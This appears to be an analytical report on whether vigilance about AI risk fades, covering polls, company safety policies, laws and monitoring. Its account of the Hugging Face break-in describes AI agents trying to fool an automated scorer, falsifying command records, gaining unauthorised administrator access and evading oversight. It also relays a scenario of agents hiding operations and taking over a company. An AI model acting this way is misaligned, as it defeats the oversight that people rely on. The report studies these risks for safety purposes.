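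This is the best evidence that advancing capabilities can keep the danger in view. A new ability led a government that had dismissed the subject to change its policy before any disaster had occurred. But the government mainly responded to hacking, the danger that Mythos had demonstrated, so the episode is weaker evidence about whether officials would act on a danger that no model had yet demonstrated.

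### What repeated polls show

Public concern, by contrast, jumped in 2023 and then leveled off. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) has the longest series. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern could have stayed flat because people got used to each advance as AI steadily improved, or because they made up their minds in 2023 and have hardly thought about it since.

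Fear of extinction has been less stable. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov (2023) that they were concerned about AI causing the end of the human race, and 43% did that November. In a late 2024 survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were concerned. Sampling error alone can't explain a drop that large, though differences between the surveys might explain part of it.

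Concern has since risen among liberals but not among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups saw the same models improve and could read about the same incidents, so those events alone don't explain the difference. People were probably also taking cues from politicians such as Trump, who has opposed slowing AI down for fear that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

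Two other survey series show different trends. Semafor reports that attitudes to AI in an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup improved for two years and then worsened in 2026. The share of workers who told YouGov they feared losing their job or hours to AI barely changed between 2023 and 2025, although job losses would be one of the most obvious reminders of the danger from AI.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
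|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| AI does more harm than good | – | – | – | 31% | nearly 40% |
| Worried about losing job or hours (workers only) | – | 35% | 35%, then 34% | 35% | – |

Wording matters a great deal in these surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls of randomly recruited people. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but 37% of people chose a middle answer when Pew offered one.

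The most alarming recent result comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of Americans said in September 2026 that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above any YouGov figure from 2023, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than AI causing the end of the human race. Comparing the two polls therefore doesn't show how much concern has grown.

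### Did the Hugging Face break-in change opinion?

The best test is a question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the July break-in. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in late September 53% did. The break-in therefore seems to have had little effect on this view, though someone could be alarmed by agents that escape control and still expect AI to be useful in their own life.

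Opinions about the speed of development don't show a jump either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February. In May, 71% gave a similar answer to YouGov (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll in late September. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Without them, its figure would have been 75%, so the later result looks, if anything, slightly lower.

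Some evidence points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a mid-September poll in which 53% of Democrats, but only 29% of Republicans, called AI's risks very serious. The Bentley-Gallup survey had also found attitudes worsening, but the break-in can't have caused that, because the survey took place earlier, in May.

### Does using AI make people less afraid of it?

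Frequent users of AI have tended to worry about it more. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. This doesn't prove that use causes worry, because people who follow AI closely probably both use it more and read more about its dangers.

But concern has not fallen as AI use has spread. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Pew's measure of concern was slightly higher the following summer, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that young people were also becoming less excited. Comparing countries, Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy ones with many daily users, according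 to Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026).

People's answers to pollsters can differ from their behavior at work. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A programmer may sincerely fear AI and still approve its requests without reading them, much as people in Moore and colleagues' study stopped mentioning weather that still made them miserable.

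### Worried voters with other priorities

About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government. But people answering a poll question about one issue do not have to weigh it against everything else they care about.

When people have to choose the issues that matter most to them, AI ranks low. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument finished on 3 June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

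Even voters who expected extinction rarely gave AI priority. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two priorities, while about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI that high. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Some of those who expected extinction but ranked AI lower may not have meant "likely" very literally. Others may have thought politicians could do nothing about it.

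Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that most people don't have AI at the front of their minds, and that on some questions around a fifth answer "not sure". The AI issues that have entered election campaigns also concern everyday life. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms, and interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose chief worry was self-driving trucks. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents doing so.

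Politicians therefore have public support for regulating AI but face little pressure to do it. In September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split almost evenly between the two, so neither party has an obvious advantage to protect. Similarly, Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on disaster preparedness.

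This could change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. His June poll came before the Hugging Face break-in, so AI may already rank higher.

### Too early for habituation to show

If people judge AI as they judge the weather, by comparing it with what they knew two to eight years earlier, then their baseline in 2026 is the systems of 2018 to 2024. For most of that period hardly anyone had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. By 2032 the baseline would be the systems of 2024 to 2030. Stable concern since 2023 is therefore weak evidence that people will not get used to AI.

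AI improved in every one of these years, so the polls can't show how long concern would last if progress or incidents stopped. Any decline since this summer would also be hard to see yet, because the latest survey Roser compared ended on 13 October, three months after the break-in.

Most of the evidence is American, and Americans may be unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. Our World in Data points out that long-running polls that ask the same question are rare even in the United States. Polls also measure attention only indirectly, because they ask about AI even if people haven't thought about it for weeks. Counts of news stories, hearings and bills would measure attention more directly.

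### Was July the last clear warning?

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to show a danger and small enough to leave time to act. Several AI safety specialists called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot or a wake-up call as soon as OpenAI admitted responsibility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself but added to the alarm over Mythos.

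Attention surged again in late August, six weeks after the incident, when METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page investigation. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains how the investigation corrected the first accounts. OpenAI's agents had already worked out how to get the test answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer, because they expected it to check whether they had cheated. Some agents cut their own runs short to help the others, and some falsified records of the commands they had run.

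Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks this may be the last clear warning. The agents left plenty of evidence because they were trying to deceive a scoring program rather than people. More capable agents trying to hide from people could do it much better, and companies could also play down what they found. Cotra expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks they could then plausibly take over the company gradually and eventually seize power outside it.

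Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the opposite lesson from the break-in. They think it supports their long-standing argument that AI's dangers will develop gradually enough for people to correct them. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. The public reacted fiercely, but Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether this will change how companies behave.

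Both sides agree that these agents did a poor job of hiding what they did. They disagree about whether agents will keep causing small, visible harms until people have learned to control them, or will learn to hide first. If four incidents happen and each has a 50% chance of being discovered, people have a 94% chance (1 − 0.5^4) of learning about at least one. If better hiding cuts the chance for each incident to 10%, that falls to 34%.

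The way this incident came to light favours Cotra's side a little. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. No other company was in a position to report this, the METR investigation did not cover it, and OpenAI's own account was brief. But OpenAI disclosed it although no law required it to, and let outsiders investigate the main attack.

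### Is the alarm a form of marketing?

AI companies have warned about their own products for years, and a warning that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes readers who dismissed the break-in as a sales pitch, or argued that software without intentions was nothing to worry about. Casey Newton, who wrote the column and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that OpenAI lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and that law enforcement got involved. He concedes that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof that its models are capable, but doubts that this would outweigh the damage.

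Newton is right about the incident itself, because Hugging Face reported it first and had no reason to advertise OpenAI's models. The suspicion is more reasonable when companies ask for rules. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the American government to plan for a coordinated slowdown, and some investors made the same accusation. A slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead, but it would also cost them a great deal, and their warnings could be true even if they are self-interested.

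The suspicion matters even where it is wrong, because AI companies are often the first to see a new danger. According to Quinnipiac University, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Warnings from victims and outside investigators will probably persuade more people than the companies' own.

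## Would today's AI safeguards survive a long quiet period?

Most of today's AI safeguards would probably weaken or disappear during a long quiet period. The strictest precautions now in use are rules that AI companies can change on their own. Laws are harder to undo, but American AI laws mostly require companies to publish and follow safety rules they write themselves.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

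Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, even though there had been no quiet period. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had repeated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed the promise to follow this rule regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as an update based on more than two years of experience.

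The company's main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

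If five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total risk is 4.9%. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to 3.9%. The pause makes the world less safe only if the risk at each of the other four then rises above about 1.25%. That could happen if customers and researchers moved to careless rivals. A much smaller rise would be enough if the company that paused was unusually safe. If its own risk was only 0.2%, the threshold for each of the others would be about 1.05%.

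Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation described there had not yet arisen, so the company gave up the promise before anything had tested it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because Anthropic still promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But its board can change any of this after consulting an independent trust, and the company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July. Anthropic noted that one of them revised the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. Frequent revision is reasonable while the technology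 changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes every change, so outsiders can at least see when the policy weakens.

Other companies have also kept the freedom to revise their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies. Eight, including Anthropic's at the time, set conditions for halting development, and all twelve allowed for revisions.

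### OpenAI's rules after its pauses

OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also had early evidence that an upcoming model had critical hacking ability. It paused again in September, after more reports of agents getting into sensitive areas. By November it was training models without an internet connection and could stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

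The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a top-priority alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Guidelines from September add that several senior executives should review the safety argument for a training run, and that any one of them should be able to veto it. Training should also stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, according to the Chinese site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The automatic stop would not have helped on 27 June, because staff answered that alert and then let the test continue. The 30-minute rule might have helped if the system had rated the alert as severe enough.

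OpenAI's safeguards still depend on its leaders, who can reject the advice of the company's safety group under its *Preparedness Framework*, although a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety arguments an "aspirational north star", and the company was still writing the framework for such arguments.

These precautions are also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, so a company spending $1 billion a year on such computing would pay about $200 million more to monitor it. After ten years without an incident, a finance director would have good reason to question that expense.

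### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Some voluntary practices have become legal duties. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. As a result, a company can no longer simply stop having a policy.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
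| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice, depending on the harm |

According to TensorFeed, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each company writes its own framework and may weaken it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect.

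SB 53 also covers few near misses. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. By contrast, aviation's reporting system collects thousands of reports of small errors every month. OpenAI has voluntarily taken some steps towards this kind of reporting. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

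The law could also come to cover fewer models without anyone voting to weaken it. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 10^25 in two years, well below the threshold. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but legislators must still adopt them. Congress could also override the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

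The EU's duties look more durable, because changing them takes the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of governments. The Commission must also review the whole AI Act every four years. But in November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left the reporting duties for the most capable general models in place. A future Commission could also keep the law unchanged but rarely enforce it.

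### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for dangerous abilities, so officials do not have to rely entirely on what companies tell them.

The British AI institute has had about £66 million a year, while Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in 2024. Ministers and officials set up both without a dedicated law, so their successors can redirect them fairly easily. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The international network of such institutes has dropped it too, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A new name does not prove neglect, since the British institute has kept testing and had published research covering more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025.

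The institutes' access to models is a bigger weakness than their names, because they have relied largely on companies agreeing to let them test models before release. A company might agree readily when the public is alarmed, but less readily after ten quiet years, when testing looks like a pointless delay. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments strengthen public institutions that test models before deployment, but this would help only if the institutions kept their funding and access.

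### What the readiness assessment measures

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, also assessed how prepared 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI, looking at 22 capabilities. Sixteen countries had what it called relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, and sixteen had them for spotting new risks. Only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Two capabilities were less common, with such arrangements in five countries each, and one of them was control over how companies deploy AI.

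The figure of six is a poor guide to how many countries track near misses, because a country can count without covering them. It needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling at least one incident since 2024. Even the top rating requires only that a country either cover near misses or have officially responded to an incident listed in a public database.

Because the measure requires a record of real incidents, a law that nobody uses doesn't count as readiness. But it would also penalise a country with an excellent system and nothing to report, so it would work badly in a long quiet period. The researchers relied on public documents up to 31 August 2026 and treated missing evidence as a "no", so they may have underestimated some countries. They also counted EU law separately for France, Germany and Italy, so the six countries may not be six independent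 efforts.

The assessment was also not designed to measure durability. None of its indicators covers whether a safeguard has an end date or secure funding beyond the current budget. It is decent evidence that governments find it easier to write standards than to build working systems, but it doesn't help much in predicting which systems would last.

### Proposals that are not yet law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these measures, the waiting period is most likely to survive a quiet decade because it would apply even if nobody was worried, while blocking training would require an official willing to do it.

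Anthropic has also circulated a bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only by proving in court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Such a risk would be hardest to prove after years without an incident. Thiokol's engineers faced much the same burden the night before *Challenger* flew, when they had to show that the motor would fail.

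The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying an advanced system, or pay at least $1 million a day. But the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and seven quiet years would make renewal much harder.

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The presidency lasts only a year, and governments lost interest within fifteen months of the 2023 agreement at Bletchley Park. The compact would have a better chance of lasting if it created regular public reports that continued under later presidencies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham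 has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order is risky because the present alarm may have faded by the time diplomats finish.

AI companies could also agree on rules among themselves. OpenAI, like Anthropic, argues that a company that holds back alone loses ground. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared safety standards. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not settled the threshold or how to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

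A voluntary agreement would spread that cost, but any member could break it. If five companies each independently had a 97% chance of keeping to the agreement in a given year, the chance of all five keeping to it for ten years would be 0.97^50, or about 22%. The real figure could be lower, since one company's departure would give the others a reason to leave.

| Safeguard | Who can weaken it | Who pays | End date | Without public pressure |
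|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | Its board | Anthropic | None | Rests on goodwill |
| OpenAI's monitoring and pause rules | Its leaders | OpenAI | None | Rests on goodwill |
| California and New York laws | State legislatures, Congress, courts | Companies and states | None | Could ratchet, but companies choose the standard |
| EU duties for general models | EU legislators, or a Commission that stops enforcing them | Companies and the EU | None, with a review every four years | Could ratchet |
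| British and American institutes | Ministers and legislatures | Taxpayers | Funding depends on later budgets | Rests on goodwill |
| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Congress | Not settled | Not settled | Waiting period could ratchet |
| Senate testing bill (proposed) | Congress | Developers and taxpayers | Seven years | Lapses unless Congress acts |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Any government that signs | Not settled | Not settled | Rests on goodwill unless countries write it into law |

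### Do these rules entrench large companies?

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is reasonable, because compliance has fixed costs. Assessments and paperwork that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01% from one that earns $50 billion. Large companies can also help write tests that suit their own methods.

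Exempting small developers avoids much of the cost. California does this with its revenue threshold, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens. But a complete exemption would leave a gap if a small company could build a very dangerous model, so the lightest rules should probably apply according to a developer's size and the strictest according to what its model can do.

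The objection is harder to answer on durability. Patashnik found that reforms last when people build their businesses around them, and AI rules would probably work the same way. Companies that had paid for compliance would want their rivals to pay too, and firms that sold mandatory testing would lobby to keep it. Their support could keep a rule in place for decades after voters had forgotten why it existed, but it would also protect a test that no longer detected anything dangerous. Making testers independent of the companies they test would partly guard against this. Under Anthropic's policy, its outside reviewers should not get all their revenue from Anthropic and similar companies, although Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

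## What does the record predict for decades in which AI appears safe?

If people let their precautions against an AI catastrophe fade, as they did with earlier dangers, the risk would probably rise during the decades when they felt safest. Those decades might pass without a catastrophe, which would make the mistake hard to notice.

### How fading vigilance adds up

Suppose that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% at full vigilance and 1% with none. Let v be the level of vigilance, from 1 down to 0, and let it halve every ten years. After t years,

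v = 0.5^(t/10)

yearly risk = 0.1% × v + 1% × (1 − v) = 1% − 0.9% × v

The yearly risk reaches 0.55% after ten years and 0.97% after fifty. To find the total risk, start with the average level of vigilance over T years, which is

(10 / (T ln 2)) × (1 − 0.5^(T/10))

Over 50 years the average is 0.28, so the average yearly risk is 1% − 0.9% × 0.28, or about 0.75%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

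1 − (1 − 0.0075)^50 ≈ 31%

If something restores vigilance to its full level every ten years, vigilance averages 0.72, the average yearly risk is 0.35% and the total risk is 16%. If vigilance never fades, the total risk is 5%.

All these inputs are invented, but halving every ten years is fairly close to what happened to some earlier precautions. At the average rate since their peaks, America's hospital preparedness grants lost half their buying power every 11 years and the health department grants every 19, though money is only part of vigilance.

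The table gives the total risk over 50 years when one assumption changes.

| Change | Vigilance never restored | Restored every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% |
| Vigilance halves every 5 years | 35% | 23% |
| Vigilance halves every 20 years | 25% | 11% |
| Risk without vigilance is 0.2% a year | 8% | 6% |
| Risk without vigilance is 5% a year | 84% | 52% |
| A law stops vigilance falling below half | 23% | 16% |
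| Half vigilance gives a risk of 0.32%, not 0.55% | 26% | 10% |

The result depends much more on how dangerous AI would be without vigilance than on how quickly vigilance fades. If that risk is only 0.2% a year, neglect does little harm and expensive precautions may not be worth having. The last row assumes that each equal loss of vigilance multiplies the risk by the same factor, so the first precautions lost matter least. Regular renewal then works especially well because it restores vigilance before the risk rises most steeply.

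Even if vigilance decays unchecked, there is a 69% chance that all 50 years pass without a catastrophe, compared with 95% if vigilance holds steady. Someone who initially thought decay and steady vigilance equally likely, and then saw 50 quiet years, should raise their estimate of the chance that vigilance held from 50% to only 58%.

The renewals in this model also arrive on schedule, whereas most real ones have needed a scare.

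### How AI differs from earlier hazards

A river changes slowly, but a company can replace its AI model or give it new powers within months. Stix and colleagues write that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and they expect commercial pressure to keep widening AI systems' permissions.

If the yearly risk without vigilance started at 1% and doubled every ten years, letting vigilance decay unchecked would raise the total risk over 50 years above 98%. Restoring vigilance every ten years would still leave the total at roughly three-quarters. The growth rate is only illustrative, but it means that a developer could keep the same precautions for decades and still face a rising risk.

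Quiet years would also be weaker evidence about AI than about floods, because an AI system might behave well only while people were watching. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used system is waiting for an opportunity that will not come for 20 years. If we would expect those 20 years to be quiet whether or not the system is waiting, they give no reason to lower the 10%. Stix and colleagues add that a system might gather resources before it does any visible harm, and people might not know whether their safeguards were what held it back.

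The third difference is commercial pressure, although some earlier industries also faced a lot of it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had installed software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in rare situations. The company later gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

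AI companies likewise write and run many of their own safety tests. None of the leading ones is much more than a decade old, whereas Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. Barkett and colleagues expect that each generation of AI that causes no catastrophe will make it harder to argue for stricter standards. However, they chose their cases from well-documented disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

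While floods and pandemics give people little practice between disasters, AI agents make small mistakes every day. Those mistakes could keep developers alert, as hundreds of daily landings do for an aircraft carrier's crew. But people have to recognise which mistakes matter, and they may not. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after finding the agents' message board.

### Automated monitors

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, a program that checks AI agents' work does not get bored after half an hour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors already do most of the review of AI research and development and pass possible problems to people. Using AI monitors probably solves the problem of tired observers, but it moves the risk of complacency to the people who decide how much to trust them.

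That could still be a good trade. If a monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and human reviewers catch half of the rest, 5% get through. If the monitor improves to 98% and the reviewers stop checking, only 2% get through. But if agents then learn to evade the monitor and it catches only 50%, half of the dangerous actions get through. Reviewers who had kept their skills would have cut that to a quarter.

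An automated checker can also check less when it is misinformed about how common errors are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model reviewed 40 drafts of financial briefs, each with a 30% chance of containing a planted error. When told that the rate was only 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups on average, a large drop given that nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. Because the cause was misinformation rather than fatigue, an engineer could fix the problem by requiring a minimum number of checks, but after ten quiet years the engineer may also believe that errors are rare.

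The monitors are easier to maintain than the skill and attention of the people who use them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this is already happening to people who supervise AI agents. Some developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Careless approvals could also do lasting damage if companies use them to train later systems. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills.

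Employers may have little reason to pay to maintain human checking skill. Better automated checking lowers the return to that skill, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, so a company that looks only at this year's results will let it decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand. Reviewers can fall behind in this way well before any failure reveals it, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

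So far, nobody has published a good test of the human reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review, and notes that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. The paper proposes planting flaws and measuring what share gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. It also proposes timing each stage from an agent's action to the monitor's alert, the human review and the repair. As with airport scanners, tests with planted flaws reveal little about kinds of failure that the testers didn't think to include.

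### If vigilance cannot last

Whether fading vigilance is fatal depends partly on how long safety measures keep working without attention. A dike needs repairs but keeps protecting people for years after they stop thinking about floods, whereas a night watchman's protection ends as soon as he stops watching.

The philosopher Toby Ord hopes humanity can reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of destroying its long-term potential "is low and stays low". *What is existential security* quotes his arithmetic from *The Precipice*. A constant risk of 1% a century would give humanity about 100 more centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe, however long the future lasted.

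These figures are hard to meet, since even at full vigilance the model's risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% a century, nearly ten times Ord's starting point. Ord replies that risk could keep falling without ever-greater effort, because some work, such as research and institution-building, also reduces risk in later centuries. If vigilance can't last, his plan depends almost entirely on such work. But he also relies on humanity becoming more prudent and patient, and the record gives little reason to expect either during a quiet period.

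In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines a world without such protection, where anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would have been almost impossible, and a few people would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. His hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level at which some discovery makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventive policing and global cooperation. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

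A vulnerability of this kind may be permanent unless someone invents a good enough defence. If it is permanent and vigilance fades, the policing has to continue without much public attention. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, governments would also need worldwide surveillance before the dangerous invention appeared, and so before any scare. The record suggests they would probably start too late. A surveillance system that did survive public indifference would also be frightening, because there might be nobody overseeing the people who ran it.

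Thorstad doubts that a short dangerous period will give way to lasting safety. In *High risk, low reward*, he calculates the value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, the cut is worth 16 extra centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries at the same risk levels, the cut is worth 2.8 extra centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the cut is worth only 1.6.

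Thorstad considers the argument that richer societies will spend enough to make themselves safe, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. Dutch flood defence offers some support, since rising property values eventually led to stricter standards. But the argument depends on consumption causing most of the risk, whereas people who worry about AI or engineered diseases blame advances in technology. Safety also benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it.

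If vigilance faded, risk would rise over time, which would strengthen Thorstad's doubts and weaken the argument that reducing today's risk secures an enormous future. The case for protecting people alive now would be just as strong, and cutting a 31% risk over 50 years to 16% would be worth a great deal to them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's effects will spread over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. They recommend resilience, meaning a society better able to withstand and recover from harm. In slides for the World Bank with the same title, Narayanan wrote of catastrophic risk, "We have work to do but we're on track."

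The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues for resilience over restricting who can build or use powerful AI, because restrictions depend on a single chokepoint that could be removed by one discovery that made models cheap to train. Resilience uses many separate defences, such as rewards for people who report software flaws and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

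Resilience may also hold up better than restrictions when a society forgets about a risk. If a restriction has a 50% chance of lapsing in a quiet decade, there is a 50% chance of losing all the protection it provides. If five separate defences each have a 50% chance of lapsing, and they lapse independently, the chance of losing all five is about 3%. The real chance would be higher, because a recession or a hostile government could cut several at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, which takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. Governments tend to neglect these when nobody is frightened.

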